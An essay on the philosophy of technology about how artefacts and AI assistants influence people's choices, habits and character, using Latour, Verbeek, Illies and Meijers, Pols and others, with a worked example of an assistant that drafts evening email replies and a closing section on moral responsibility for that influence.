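# Capacities to influence: how technologies and AI systems shape human decisions and character

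## What it means for a technology to influence people

A technology influences a person when it affects what that person believes, wants, notices, chooses or habitually does. Philosophers of technology, sociologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study this influence. Their examples cover all sorts of artefacts (made things), including door hinges, speed bumps, hospital scanners and, more recently, AI assistants. An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that converses with a person and may act for them.

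A technology makes a difference to a person if they would have believed, wanted, noticed or done something else without it. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) turned this comparison into a working rule for learning what a thing does, which is to imagine what people or other things would have to do if it were absent. He used the example of a door hinge. Without hinges, anyone who wanted to enter a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again afterwards, instead of just giving the door a gentle push. The difference in work measures what the hinge contributes.

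A claim about influence compares one set of surroundings with another, so what people would "otherwise" do depends on what replaces the technology. If a speed bump is removed and the road is left bare, many drivers will go faster. If a police officer stands at the kerb instead, perhaps none will. The same bump therefore has a large influence compared with a bare road and hardly any compared with an officer. Removing one artefact also leaves people under the influence of others. In *Morality in Design*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008) makes this point against people who see speed limiters in cars as a threat to freedom. Wide roads, gentle bends and strong engines already encourage drivers to speed.

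The definition is also wider than persuasion. In *Persuasive Computers*, the American researcher BJ Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to change what people think, feel or do, and an attempt requires an intention. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas without persuading anyone. Plenty of technological influence is also unintended. Verbeek gives the example of the mobile phone, which lets people ring each other at any time and so seems to have led young people to make fewer fixed appointments, though no designer intended this.

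### Hammers, speed bumps and sonograms

Some artefacts mainly enable people to do what they have already decided to do. When a person picks up a hammer to hang a picture, her attention is on the nail, as Verbeek (2006) notes in *Materializing Morality*, borrowing the example from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

A technology that enables people to do what they want can also lead them into habits they never aimed for. In another of Verbeek's examples, a person who wants to prepare meals quickly buys a microwave oven and may end up regularly eating instant meals alone, because the microwave makes that kind of meal so much easier than others.

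A speed bump changes which action a driver chooses. Latour reports that its French name translates as "laid policeman". A road sign affects only drivers who read it and care what it means, but a speed bump can damage a car's suspension, so even a driver with no concern for the children on the pavement will brake. The driver's action improves while their reasons may stay the same, which is one source of the later disputes about whether such devices improve people's character or only their behaviour.

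The coin lock on a supermarket trolley works similarly but more gently. The shopper puts in a coin to release the trolley and gets it back by returning the trolley to the rack. A shopper who leaves the trolley in the car park loses the coin. The lock makes one option less attractive without removing it, and the theory of action schemes starts from changes of this kind. Other devices come close to removing an option. Verbeek adds that some Dutch supermarkets have trolleys whose wheels lock outside a set area. Latour describes a Berlin door key that tenants can pull out of the lock only after they have locked the door behind them. He found a loophole even there, because a tenant can turn the bolt while the door is open, which then keeps the door from shutting.

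A sonogram, the ultrasound picture of a fetus, influences people at an earlier point, by changing how they see the situation in which they have to choose. It is the central case in Verbeek's *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008). At the time, Dutch clinics offered two routine scans. The first, at ten to twelve weeks, measured the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, whose thickness indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, checked the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under conditions, until the twenty-fourth week.

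Couples mostly came for the pleasure of a first picture, but some left having to decide whether to test further and what to do about a bad result. The neck measurement gave only a probability, and certainty required a further, invasive test that carried, by Verbeek's figure, about a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage. Parents could not avoid choosing by declining the scan, because once scans are routine, going without one is also a choice, and one that other people may call irresponsible.

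An ultrasound scan can influence expectant parents in opposite directions. The image shows the fetus apart from the mother's body and at about the size of a newborn, so parents see a small person and may grow attached. The measurements present the fetus as a patient with risks. Verbeek thinks the image may discourage abortion and the measurements may encourage it.

It is harder to say how much of this happens in practice. Verbeek's account is mostly interpretation, and his evidence for an effect on behaviour is a Dutch newspaper report that the twenty-week scan appeared to increase abortions for lesser defects such as a harelip. *A routine tool with far-reaching influence*, a study of Australian midwives' views, lends the general picture some support. The midwives associated ultrasound with choice and reassurance, but also with parental anxiety and hard dilemmas, and they questioned whether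 women's choice to have a routine scan was fully informed. These impressions come from professionals who watch parents decide, so they make it credible that ultrasound changes the parents' situation, but they don't show by how much.

Verbeek uses the term "technological mediation" for the way technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it. On perception, he follows the American philosopher Don Ihde, who held that an instrument always strengthens some aspects of what people perceive and weakens others. An infrared camera, for example, removes most of a tree's visible detail but lets the viewer tell whether the tree is healthy. On action, Verbeek follows Latour and the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, who called the behaviour that a design favours its "script". The term is only an analogy with a film script, since users can depart from it.

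Mediation also depends on who uses a thing and where. Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter as aids for people who could not hear or see well, but other users put them to different uses. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger recounts Verbeek's thought experiment about a plastic coffee cup, which people throw away where they think plastic is worthless but might keep where they prize it. Understanding how a technology influences people therefore requires studying how they use it, not only how it was designed.

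### Where the subject came from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, philosophers for much of the twentieth century tended to treat technology as one large phenomenon and to view it negatively. Latour's 1992 essay instead examined specific devices, such as seat belts and door-closers. He thought that sociologists trying to explain what holds a society together and makes people behave reasonably well had missed most of the answer because they looked only at people. The "missing masses" of his title are the artefacts. Verbeek combined Latour's analysis of action with Ihde's analysis of perception and concluded that if designs help determine how people act, then engineers are engaged in a moral activity when they design, whether or not they see it that way. His book *Moralizing Technology* (2011) develops this argument, including the contested suggestion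 that artefacts share in moral agency.

Fogg, who came to the subject from computing, coined the word "captology" in 1996 from "computers as persuasive technologies", and in *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) he proposed it as a field of study to a conference on human-computer interaction. His examples were mild, such as a CD-ROM to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables and a web program to encourage a retired couple to keep building their home page. He held that machines have no intentions, so the intention behind a persuasive computer has to come from a person. That person may be the designer, someone who passes the device on, like a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier, or the user, like somebody who buys a calorie counter to change how they eat. Describing the influence of an AI assistant requires both Fogg's definition, which covers attempts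 to change people, and Verbeek's, which covers every effect, intended or not.

### What an AI assistant can do that a speed bump cannot

A speed bump is the same for every driver, every day. Latour once slowed down on a motorway for a flag-waving road worker who turned out to be a dummy. In a 1992 joke about engineers, he imagined giving it electronic eyes so that it would wave only when a car approached, and making it wave faster when drivers failed to obey. Software now routinely responds to people's presence and behavior in much the same way.

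Fogg had already observed that people respond to computers socially when a machine has a voice, plays a role such as coach or assistant, or follows manners such as greeting and taking turns. In his later book, *Persuasive Technology*, he listed advantages computers have over human persuaders, including persistence and the ability to handle huge volumes of data and operate at any scale. His example of a computer in a social role was a cartoon figure on a CD-ROM who praised children for eating vegetables. The designers had to prepare that praise in advance. An AI assistant composes its sentences during the conversation, so it can respond to a user's specific objection. It can also draw on the user's mail and calendar, keep a record of earlier conversations, and try a different approach when one fails.

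A technology can also act without being prompted. *What is proactive AI* (2026), an explainer by the software company Proton, calls AI that does this proactive and gives Meta's assistant Muse as an example. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the technology columnist M.G. Siegler reported in October that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, and that most people had no idea what to do with such assistants. The ranking reflects how many people are installing Muse, so it doesn't show how much Muse changes what they do.

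A month later, in *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler described handing his inbox over to AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. He had probably long spent more time managing mail than answering it. He jokingly predicted a new excuse for not replying: the agent failed to flag the message. An agent like this influences what its owner notices, because the owner may never see a message it passes over and has no easy way to tell.

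### One evening and its effects

Suppose a woman picks up her phone at half past eight in the evening to check tomorrow's weather. She had planned to leave her work mail until morning. But the phone's assistant, which she has given access to that mail, notifies her without being asked that three messages have arrived since six o'clock and that a reply to each is ready. She can send the replies with one tap.

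The right comparison is the same evening without the notice. If she taps, the assistant has changed when she works, and perhaps also what she tells her colleagues, since the wording is not hers. If she puts the phone down, the assistant may still have changed something, because she now knows that three messages are waiting and leaving them until morning has become a decision, much as going without a scan did for the parents. The offer combines what the simpler artefacts do separately. The drafts enable action, as the hammer does. The single tap makes answering more attractive, which is the reverse of the coin lock's effect. The notice changes how she sees the evening by bringing work into it.

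Whether any of this is bad for her depends partly on her autonomy, her ability to decide and act on reasons and values that she can recognise as her own. If she likes a clear inbox and is glad of the help, she may have lost nothing. If she had resolved to keep her evenings free but answered all three messages anyway, the tap may have led her to act against her own values. An observer could not tell the two cases apart. Verbeek argues that freedom is a person's ability to relate to whatever shapes them, rather than the absence of influence, since nobody lives without influence. This seems right but incomplete, because he also grants that most technological mediation takes effect before people reflect on it, and it is hard to take a stance towards something one has not noticed. In this respect, an assistant that shows a notice is easier to deal with than one that silently sorts the mail. Whether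 such an offer could be manipulation is a separate and disputed question.

Repetition can form a habit, which is behaviour that a person has performed so often that it takes little thought. Latour's essay opens with his car, which sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt. One bad-tempered morning he held out for twenty seconds before giving in. He then considered two other drivers, one who buckles up from routine before any alarm can sound, and one whose car will not start until the belt is on. A policeman at the roadside would see no difference between them. In an old car that has no alarm and starts without the belt, however, the first driver will probably buckle up while the second may not. Influence on habit can outlast the device, so testing for it requires observing what people do after the device is gone.

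Character is broader than any one habit. It consists of a person's fairly stable dispositions to feel, judge and act, including virtues such as patience and vices such as cowardice. Forming character through repeated action is called habituation. One evening's offer will not alter the woman's character, but a year of such offers might leave her quicker to help her colleagues, unable to leave a message unanswered until morning, or much as she was.

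## What a capacity to influence is

Nobody can observe in advance how a year of the assistant's evening offers will affect one woman. But she and the assistant's designers may want to know how it could affect her before she gives it access to her mail. Verbeek asks design ethics to anticipate a technology's influence on its users, which makes this question part of an engineer's job. At the design stage the technology has no users yet, so engineers can study only its capacity to influence them.

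Technology ethicists discuss the capacity or power of artefacts to influence people, but they have no agreed definition of it. Some particular capacities have names. In *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes* (2014), the philosophers Illies and Meijers mention the psychiatrist Humphry Osmond, who in 1957 coined "sociopetality" for the quality of a place that encourages people to form stable relationships. In homes for the elderly, small, well-lit rooms with comfortable furniture have this quality.

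Most of a working definition comes from Latour's comparison between a situation with a thing and the same situation without it. A system has a capacity to influence a person in some respect, under stated conditions, if something it could do under those conditions would make a difference to that person in that respect. A speed bump does something in this sense by lying in the road.

"The assistant can influence people" leaves most of this unspecified. A fuller claim would be that the assistant, with access to this woman's mail and permission to send notices, can influence whether she answers work messages after eight in the evening. Someone could test this by letting the assistant send notices on some evenings and not others.

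Without the conditions, almost anything would qualify. A dictionary, for example, could change how someone drives if it fell from a bridge onto their windscreen. The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes "ability", what someone could do if circumstances were suitable, from "ableness", what they can do in their actual circumstances. An assistant without access to the woman's mail has the ability to draft her replies but not the ableness. One tap on a permission screen would give it access, so anyone who assesses the assistant should say whether they assume it has that access.

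### Two mistakes about power

In an essay for Circus Bazaar, the political theorist Steven Lukes describes power in its most minimal sense as the capacity of some source to produce effects, as in "horsepower". A capacity to influence people is a power in this sense. In their books on power, Morriss and Lukes warn against two mistakes that are just as easy to make about technology.

The "exercise fallacy" is the mistake of treating a power as the same thing as its use. Lukes made it himself in 1974, when he defined power by what happens when one party affects another against their interests. He withdrew the definition in the 2005 edition of the same book because a power that nobody uses is still a power. A speed bump, for example, keeps its power to slow cars when the road is empty. Similarly, an assistant that has never tried to sell its user anything may be very good at selling, and a log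 of their past conversations would not show it. One observed effect is enough to prove a capacity, but the absence of effects is weak evidence against one unless the conditions that would produce the effect were present.

The "vehicle fallacy" equates a power with the resources behind it. An example is judging an AI system's capacity to influence by the size of the model, the computing power that runs it or the number of people who have installed it. One copy of a model may sit in an app that reads a woman's mail every day while an identical copy sits behind a web page she has never visited, and only the first can have much effect on her evening. Counting resources can still be useful if they are measured relative to what others have. A sum of money that buys a lot of influence in a poor town may buy none in a rich one. Similarly, an assistant's knowledge of someone's week probably gives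 it more influence if no spouse or colleague knows as much.

Writers on AI and power often focus on power that is being used. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies the title term to automated systems that serve to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. This is a reasonable way to pick out the systems that most urgently need justification, but it would miss a system that could determine these things but that nobody yet uses to do so.

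Writers also disagree about whose power it is. An abstract of Lazar's earlier work, MINT Lab's *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, presents AI as a means by which some people exercise power over others. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that certain advanced systems are now centres of power themselves as well as instruments, and can structure people's preferences and constrain their choices. They mean this as a claim about how the systems function and do not attribute personhood to them. The working definition applies on either view, because an assistant can make a difference to its user whether the power ultimately belongs to the assistant, its maker or its owner.

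A definition that required intention would be too narrow. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Pablo Gilabert examines Rainer Forst's proposal that power is agents' capacity to intentionally influence what others think and do. That definition covers a minister or an advertiser, but not Verbeek's mobile phone, because a phone has no intentions.

### Action schemes

According to Illies and Meijers, artefacts influence people by changing their options. They use the term "action scheme" for the set of actions open to a person in a given situation, each attractive to some degree. A speed bump leaves a driver who is late for work free to drive fast, but makes that option less attractive.

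Illies and Meijers describe three sorts of context that shape a scheme. The physical context includes the height of the bump and the quality of the brakes, the social context includes traffic rules and the price of repairs, and the intentional context includes the driver's beliefs, desires, moods and memories. In their example, a driver has just had a row with her husband and wrongly suspects him of an affair because she found a long blond hair on his overcoat. She may see the bump as a chance to ruin the car, which is precious to him, and accelerate. The bump therefore has a capacity to make this driver speed up as well as a capacity to slow most drivers down.

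A technology's capacity to influence someone depends on how that person sees the situation when acting. A phone's designer may know dozens of functions, but a function the owner has never heard of is not part of her action scheme. A designer who reasons from the full list will overestimate the phone's influence on people.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a change in behaviour an artefact has caused. The Pruitt-Igoe housing project, designed in 1951, had 2,870 apartments in eleven-storey blocks. Vandalism and crime became so bad that the authorities demolished it after about twenty years. Some critics blamed the architecture, which looked like a prison to the very poor tenants. Others blamed shoddy construction, paternalistic rules, racial segregation and welfare laws that broke up families. Illies and Meijers suggest comparing different buildings whose residents are alike and live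 under the same regulations, which repeats Latour's comparison while holding the other influences constant.

### The evening in numbers

Suppose that at half past eight the woman with the assistant has three options. Calling a friend has an attractiveness of 6 out of ten, reading 5 and answering mail 3. The drafted replies remove most of the work of answering mail, which raises its attractiveness to 7.

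| Option | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a friend | 6 | 6 |
| Reading | 5 | 5 |
| Answering mail | 3 | 7 |

She can still do everything she could do before, and her friend and her book are as attractive as they were, but she is now most likely to choose the mail.

How much likelier she is to answer her mail depends on how she chooses. Illies and Meijers hold that a person who acts without reflection does whatever is most attractive, so the drafts would switch her from calling her friend to answering her mail every time. When she deliberates, an option's attractiveness only indicates how likely she is to choose it. They give no formula for this, but a simple one would make the chances proportional to the scores. The chance that she answers her mail would then rise from 3 in 14, or 21%, to 7 in 18, or 39%, and the chance that she calls her friend would fall from 43%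 to 33%. She would still spend most such evenings on something other than mail. The assistant therefore has a good deal more influence over her when she is too tired to reflect.

The same push can also have different results depending on what it competes with. If the drafts were clumsy and she had to rewrite them, they might raise answering mail only to 5.5, and an unreflective woman would still call her friend. If the friend were away that evening, the same clumsy drafts would be enough to make her answer mail instead of reading her book. For someone who dislikes her job so much that answering mail starts at 1, even the full four points would only bring it level with reading.

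The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. If the only evidence that the mail had reached 7 were that she answered it, saying she answered it because it was the most attractive option would explain nothing. An observer would need a separate measure, such as the minutes the drafts save her or what she says she would rather be doing.

Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011), in *Action Schemes*, went further and argued that the theory, as Illies and Meijers first published it in 2009, was internally inconsistent. They also suggested how to avoid the problem. Judging by the passages that Illies and Meijers quote in their reply, the problem is that action schemes seem to be both a way of describing a person's situation and something that moves the person to act. If they move people, they have to be real and located somewhere, and attractiveness begins to look like a feeling.

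Illies and Meijers answer that an action scheme is just a list of options. People are motivated by their desires, emotions and beliefs, including the knowledge that a new option exists. They also don't accept that attractiveness is a feeling, since the attractiveness of driving depends on cost, fuel and time as well as on emotion. They concede that their earlier talk of "sets" of actions may have misled readers into looking for an extra entity.

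This reply seems to remove the inconsistency, but it also limits what the theory can explain. A list can record that the drafts made answering mail more attractive, but explaining why requires looking at what the woman believes and wants, or at the facts she is responding to.

### Reasons for action

The philosopher Auke Pols holds that an artefact influences what people do because facts about it alter their reasons for action. He follows another philosopher, Jonathan Dancy, in treating a reason as a fact that counts for or against doing something. *Can affordances be reasons?* (2023) contrasts this with the view that reasons are states of mind. If someone walks to the fridge, her reason on the state-of-mind view is her desire for a drink and her belief that she will find one there. On Dancy's view, her reason is the fact that there is something to drink in the fridge.

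Whether a fact is a reason, and how strong a reason it is, depends on other facts. A speed bump ahead is a reason to slow down because hitting it fast would damage the car or hurt the driver's back. Excellent suspension can cancel that reason. A frail grandmother in the passenger seat makes it stronger, although her presence would not be a reason to slow down on a flat road.

Pols uses this idea to clarify two terms from Latour and Verbeek, who wrote that artefacts "prescribe" and "invite" actions. An artefact prescribes an action when it gives people reasons against doing anything else. A seat-belt alarm prescribes softly, since a stubborn driver can put up with the noise. A barrier that rises out of the road is a hard prescription, because it makes driving on impossible and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

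An invitation influences people without threatening them. A soft invitation only draws attention to reasons people already had. Some cars, for instance, now display engine efficiency where the speedometer used to be. The engine is the same, but the driver has something else to respond to. A hard invitation changes the reasons themselves. A staircase that plays piano notes underfoot adds a reason to take the stairs. A large, heavy car may remove a reason not to drive recklessly, if its driver is less likely to get hurt in a crash.

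The evening offer contains both kinds of invitation. Three messages were already waiting, so the notice makes the woman aware of a reason she already had. The drafts change the balance of her reasons by reducing the effort of writing, which had been her main reason not to answer. This explanation is more informative than a rise from 3 to 7. It also suggests that if the assistant sent the notice without the drafts, she would know about the messages but still face the work of answering them.

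An account based on reasons can also explain why a design fails to influence people. In the 1950s, Dutch shoppers could buy the Ruton Robot, a household appliance that served as a vacuum cleaner and a food mixer, among other things. The technology was sound, but people found it repulsive to clean the house and prepare food with the same machine. They knew what it could do but didn't see that as a good reason to own one.

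Pols turns the case into a set of questions for designers, who can ask whether the right facts were present, whether people knew about them, whether those facts counted as reasons for these particular people, and whether they were strong enough to move anyone. An assistant's evening offer could fail at any of these points. The drafts might be bad, the woman's phone might be on silent, or she might see three perfect replies and leave them unsent because she has promised her daughter not to work at night. An observer would see the same unanswered mail each time, but a better product could have changed the outcome only in the first two cases.

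Pols himself raises the objection that people also respond to things that seem to give them no reason at all. Products sell better at eye level than on the bottom shelf, and screens on trams hold passengers' attention while showing nothing worth watching. He replies that looking away takes effort, which is a reason, if a poor one, to keep watching. This is fairly convincing for the screen but less so for the shelf, because a shopper may not have noticed the packet near the floor, in which case she never weighed the effort of bending down. Action schemes handle her case better, since an option she is unaware of is missing from her repertoire.

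False information is another awkward case. A pedestrian may press a button at a crossing without knowing that it is broken. On Dancy's view, the pedestrian only seems to have a reason to press it, yet the button has influenced what they did. Pols allows for this and calls an invitation that rests on false information a deception. The distinction between real and apparent reasons hardly matters for measuring influence, because an assistant that wrongly marks a message as urgent can interrupt someone's evening as much as one that marks it correctly.

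### Six mechanisms of moral change

Action schemes and reasons both concern a person, or at most a group, with a choice to make. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) ask how technology changes what whole societies consider right or worth having. They study people's moral beliefs and habits, and take no position on whether moral truth itself can change. They describe six mechanisms but don't claim that the list is complete.

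Technology changes people's options, usually by adding to them. Mechanical ventilation let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, and so preserve organs that would otherwise have been lost. This raised the question of whether doctors may keep people alive for this purpose. Most ethicists decided they may, preferably with prior consent, and the debate led to a new understanding of death as brain death.

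Technology can also increase or reduce the drawbacks of an existing option. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% a year to less than 5%. Sex outside marriage became much less risky, and in many places it went from shameful to widely accepted. These two mechanisms correspond closely to the repertoire and the attractiveness in an action scheme.

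Other mechanisms concern relationships. Technology makes new relationships possible. For example, modern transport lets a gay teenager leave a conservative village for a city with a large gay community. Technology also changes what people expect of each other. Now that most employees carry a connected phone, many employers expect a prompt answer to every email, and some countries have responded with laws against out-of-hours demands from managers.

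Technology can also shift the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers before and after customers began to buy by internet and phone. In the showroom, salespeople had lied and faked urgency to get customers to sign the same day. Once customers could compare prices and hang up, the salespeople became more honest.

The last mechanism is a change in moral perception, which new information or metaphors can cause. Sætra's example is "robotomorphy", the tendency to think of humans as similar to robots. People who think this way may come to see any departure from machine-like rationality as a fault to eliminate, and may then be more willing to let algorithms steer them.

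The evidence behind these examples varies a lot. Barley observed and interviewed people at work, whereas robotomorphy is a plausible conjecture. Household machines are another case of changed expectations, but scholars disagree even about the direction of the effect. Some find that washing machines freed women to take jobs outside the home. Others argue that they raised the standard of cleanliness and left women with more washing than before. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these histories because, they argue, expectations within the household changed either way. That is reasonable for a catalogue of mechanisms, but predicting the effect of the next household machine would require knowing which history is right.

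The mechanisms also overlap, and one change can lead to another. Danaher and Sætra treat changed expectations as partly a result of changed options and costs. They also report the economist Marina Adshade's argument that contraception helped make births to unmarried parents more acceptable. Once sex outside marriage was acceptable, some couples had it without contraception and others had contraception fail, so more children were born to unmarried parents and the stigma of that faded too.

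The woman's assistant could have a similar effect. If enough people in her office send its drafted replies in the evening, quick answers become normal there. The assistant can then influence a colleague who has never installed it.

### How capacities differ

Systems can influence people in very different ways. FutureLearn's *How can you design moral technology?*, part of an online course, sorts technological influences by how visible and how forceful they are, with coercion high on both. FutureLearn's *Anticipating the Moral Dimensions of Technology-in-design* describes a scheme by the philosopher Steven Dorrestijn that adds where a technology affects people. A turnstile works "to the hand", by physically stopping those without a ticket, while an energy meter works "before the eye", by giving people a signal.

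For comparing capacities it is useful to have five dimensions:

- Strength is how far, or how probably, the system would change what the person does or thinks.
- Reach is how many people it could influence, and in how many parts of their lives.
- Duration is how long the change would last, including after the system has gone.
- Detectability is how easily the person, or anyone else, could tell.
- Ease of refusal is how little it would cost the person to decline.

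A turnstile's influence is strong, obvious and hard to refuse, but it ends when a person leaves the station. The order in which an assistant lists someone's messages has a much weaker influence on any one reply. The person could easily refuse that influence if they knew about it, but an influence that is hard to detect can go unrefused however easy it would be to refuse.

A capacity that nobody has used is the hardest to place on these scales. Suppose an assistant could put every message from a particular sender at the bottom of the list, but its maker has never had it do so. The capacity exists if the stated conditions include an instruction from the maker. It might reach every user at once through a single update, and a trial with volunteers could estimate its strength. But users have nothing to detect or refuse yet, and the only precaution they can take is to withhold access to their mail.

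Energy-saving light bulbs are an example of an unintended capacity. They were designed to cut electricity consumption, but Illies and Meijers point out that they also made it cheap to leave a light on, and many people then left lights on for longer. The effect on one household in one evening was presumably tiny, but it reached an enormous number of people, and anyone could have resisted it by switching off the light. None of the five dimensions concerns intention, and people would have left their lights on just as long if an electricity company had planned it. Intention matters more for blame and for what Illies and Meijers call second-order responsibility, the responsibility for the options that one's designs open, close or make attractive to others.

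Finally, a capacity may exist only because of the state a person is in. Imagine a chatbot that asks its users how their day went. It keeps a lonely man talking until one in the morning, while his neighbour, who has a full house, closes the same app after a minute. In Dancy's terms, the man's loneliness enables the fact that something will answer him to be a reason for opening the app. The chatbot has a capacity to influence him even if that capacity depends on his weakness, because the working definition names a person and a set of conditions to cover such cases.

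Averages hide capacities of this kind. If one user in twenty is lonely in this way and stays an hour longer each night, while the others are unaffected, the average user stays three minutes longer, which sounds harmless. The man also loses more than his neighbour by refusing, because closing the app ends his only conversation of the day. If he made a friend, the capacity could disappear without any change to the software. It could also sustain itself if he spends nights talking to the chatbot when he might have met someone.

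## Who is responsible for a technology's influence

A lonely man who talks to a chatbot until one in the morning may be too tired to drive safely the next day. If he has an accident, he could blame himself or the company that built the chatbot. Verbeek and some other philosophers of technology argue that artefacts have a share in moral agency, although blaming the chatbot itself seems misguided. If these philosophers are right, people may have to rethink who is responsible for what someone does under a machine's influence.

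The philosopher Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, describes the standard notion of a moral agent as a being that can reason about right and wrong and act accordingly, that others expect to behave morally, and that has to answer for what it does. An AI system does not meet this definition just because it is called an agent. A person who finds a wallet, thinks about keeping it and then takes it to the police is acting as a moral agent. Young children are not yet moral agents, and lawnmowers are not moral agents either.

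### Verbeek's argument

In his ultrasound article, Verbeek concludes that moral agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artifacts". His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Artefacts help shape what people do and how they perceive the situations in which they act.
2. When people act with artefacts, nobody can cleanly separate the two, because each partly makes the other what it is.
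3. The intentions behind such actions therefore come from the person and the artefact together.
4. So moral agency belongs to the combination.

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, draw up a similar list in order to criticize it. They begin with the bombing of the Moscow metro in March 2010, which killed 39 people. Most people would hold the bombers, and perhaps their helpers, responsible, but hardly anyone would blame the bomb.

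They accept that artefacts have large effects on people, including effects that nobody foresaw. Revolving doors, for example, were meant to keep out the wind but also kept out people in wheelchairs. But they deny that the doors did anything. In their view, the people who decided to make or sell the doors were the ones who acted. Contributing to an effect is different from acting, just as a storm can sink a ship without being responsible for it. This distinction seems right, but it shows only that having such effects is not enough to make something an agent. It is compatible with most of Verbeek's starting point, since an ultrasound scan changes what parents see and what they have to decide, whether or not anyone calls the scanner active.

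The claim that people and artefacts are inseparable is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it is false, since a solar-powered satellite would still exist for decades if all humans died tomorrow. If it means only that technology depends on human knowledge, then people are just as inseparable from Saturn, which they also know a good deal about. Peterson and Spahn think the most promising reading is that technology changes what counts as a person or a thing, as when ultrasound turns the fetus into a patient. They object that this reading confuses how people come to hold a belief with whether the belief is justified. Many people's moral views depend partly on what the Pope says, but they and the Pope are still separate people.

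Verbeek's best defence is that his claim is about decisions. In a symposium on his book *Moralizing Technology* that Selinger introduced, he points out that nobody developed ultrasound in order to change abortion practices. Parents now face a decision that no inventor, doctor or official planned for them, so human intentions cannot fully explain it. That is a good reason to include the scanner in the explanation, but a weaker reason to stop distinguishing it from the parents. We can distinguish two causes even when an outcome needs both, as a fire needs both oxygen and a match.

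Verbeek bases his claim about intentions on the Latin *intendere*, "to direct". A fountain pen is slow, so it directs a writer towards thinking a sentence through, while a word processor makes it easy to write first and revise later. Peterson and Spahn answer that a path through an Alpine valley also directs people, and nobody thinks it has intentions. In the symposium, Peterson replaced the binoculars and thermometers in one of Verbeek's passages with mountains, and found that the passage worked just as well for the Matterhorn. Verbeek replied that he had meant only that technologies help shape human intentions. That is plausible, but it adds little to the first step of his argument.

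The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, another contributor to Selinger's symposium, identifies a separate problem with the conclusion, which is that a part need not share the properties of the whole. For example, he can think, but it does not follow that his leg can. So even if a person and a gun together form an agent, the gun may have no agency. Peterson adds that Verbeek wants to hold both the shooter and the combination responsible, which makes two agents for one shot, and he asks why the gun should not be a third.

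Verbeek says that critics have misread him. He argues that technologies are involved in moral agency but are not moral agents themselves. In his view, human beings don't have moral agency by themselves either, because they always act in a world that technology has helped to shape. Verbeek seems to use "agency" for the whole process that produces a moral action, while his critics use it for the being that can answer for the action. The critics' use is more helpful for questions of responsibility, especially since Verbeek himself accepts that technologies cannot bear responsibility.

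Artefacts can matter morally even if we reject his use of the word. Van de Poel compares them to laws, which influence behaviour and can be good or bad without being agents. Peterson and Spahn's own position, the "weak neutrality thesis", is that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects, but sometimes change the moral evaluation of an action. Suppose a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. Pressing it kills ten million people if the suitcase contains a small atomic bomb and hurts nobody if it is empty. Anyone who thinks consequences matter at all will judge the two acts differently, even though the terrorist's intention was the same.

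Peterson and Spahn call artefacts neutral tools with at most instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else. "Neutral" is misleading, since on their view a bomb can still make pressing a button much worse. Their thesis is compatible with nearly everything Verbeek reports about expectant parents, but it rules out assigning any responsibility to the scanner. Verbeek does not want to hold the scanner responsible either. He argues that noticing what artefacts do makes designers more responsible, because they can then anticipate those effects and design for them.

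### Responsibility for other people's options

Illies and Meijers give designers a second-order responsibility for how a design changes the user's options, without treating artefacts as agents. In their view, the user remains responsible for what she does unless someone forces her to act, in which case the person who forced her is responsible instead.

Second-order responsibility is easy to confuse with indirect responsibility. Whether responsibility is direct or indirect depends on how much else had to happen before the effect. A supermarket manager who has coin locks fitted to the trolleys is directly responsible for making it costly to abandon one. If a shopper then misses her bus because she went back to the rack for her coin, the manager is at most indirectly responsible.

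Peterson and Spahn think Illies and Meijers are mistaken to call a set of possible actions morally good or bad. They argue that only actions themselves can be, just as each book in a library can be green while the set of books has no colour. They also imagine engineers inventing a source of plentiful, safe and clean energy that everyone knows nobody will ever use. Illies and Meijers's view implies that this invention improves the world because it lets people do something good that they could not do before, which Peterson and Spahn find hard to believe.

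Illies and Meijers reply that moral philosophers judge many things besides actions, including motives and character. They imagine someone in a trolley car with failing brakes whose only two options both kill people. Her situation would be better if she had a third option that killed nobody. The argument is convincing, and it is compatible with Peterson and Spahn's point about the unused energy source. A good option improves the situation people are in, but if they ignore it, the outcome is no better and they may be more to blame.

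Another objection is that nature changes people's options too. A faster yacht makes it easier to sail from Syracuse to Athens, but a storm or a new volcanic island can matter just as much to the sailor. Illies and Meijers answer that people are responsible only for changes that can be traced to someone's intentional action, such as building the yacht.

Peterson and Spahn also point out that creating options for others is itself an action, so "second-order" responsibility is really ordinary responsibility. They are right, but the term is still useful when harm comes about through somebody else's choice, because designers are then tempted to deny responsibility on the grounds that the user chose freely. Illies and Meijers think the user's free choice does not settle who is responsible. For the energy-saving bulbs that people left on for longer, they suggest designing bulbs that switch themselves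 off in an empty room.

### Artefacts as moral factors

Brey judges a concept by its usefulness, meaning whether it draws attention to something important without hiding something else. Calling a speed bump a moral agent draws attention to its effect on drivers, but hides the fact that a driver can argue with a police officer, while changing a speed bump requires rebuilding or removing it. He adds that the intention to slow cars belonged to the people who designed and installed the bump, not to the bump itself.

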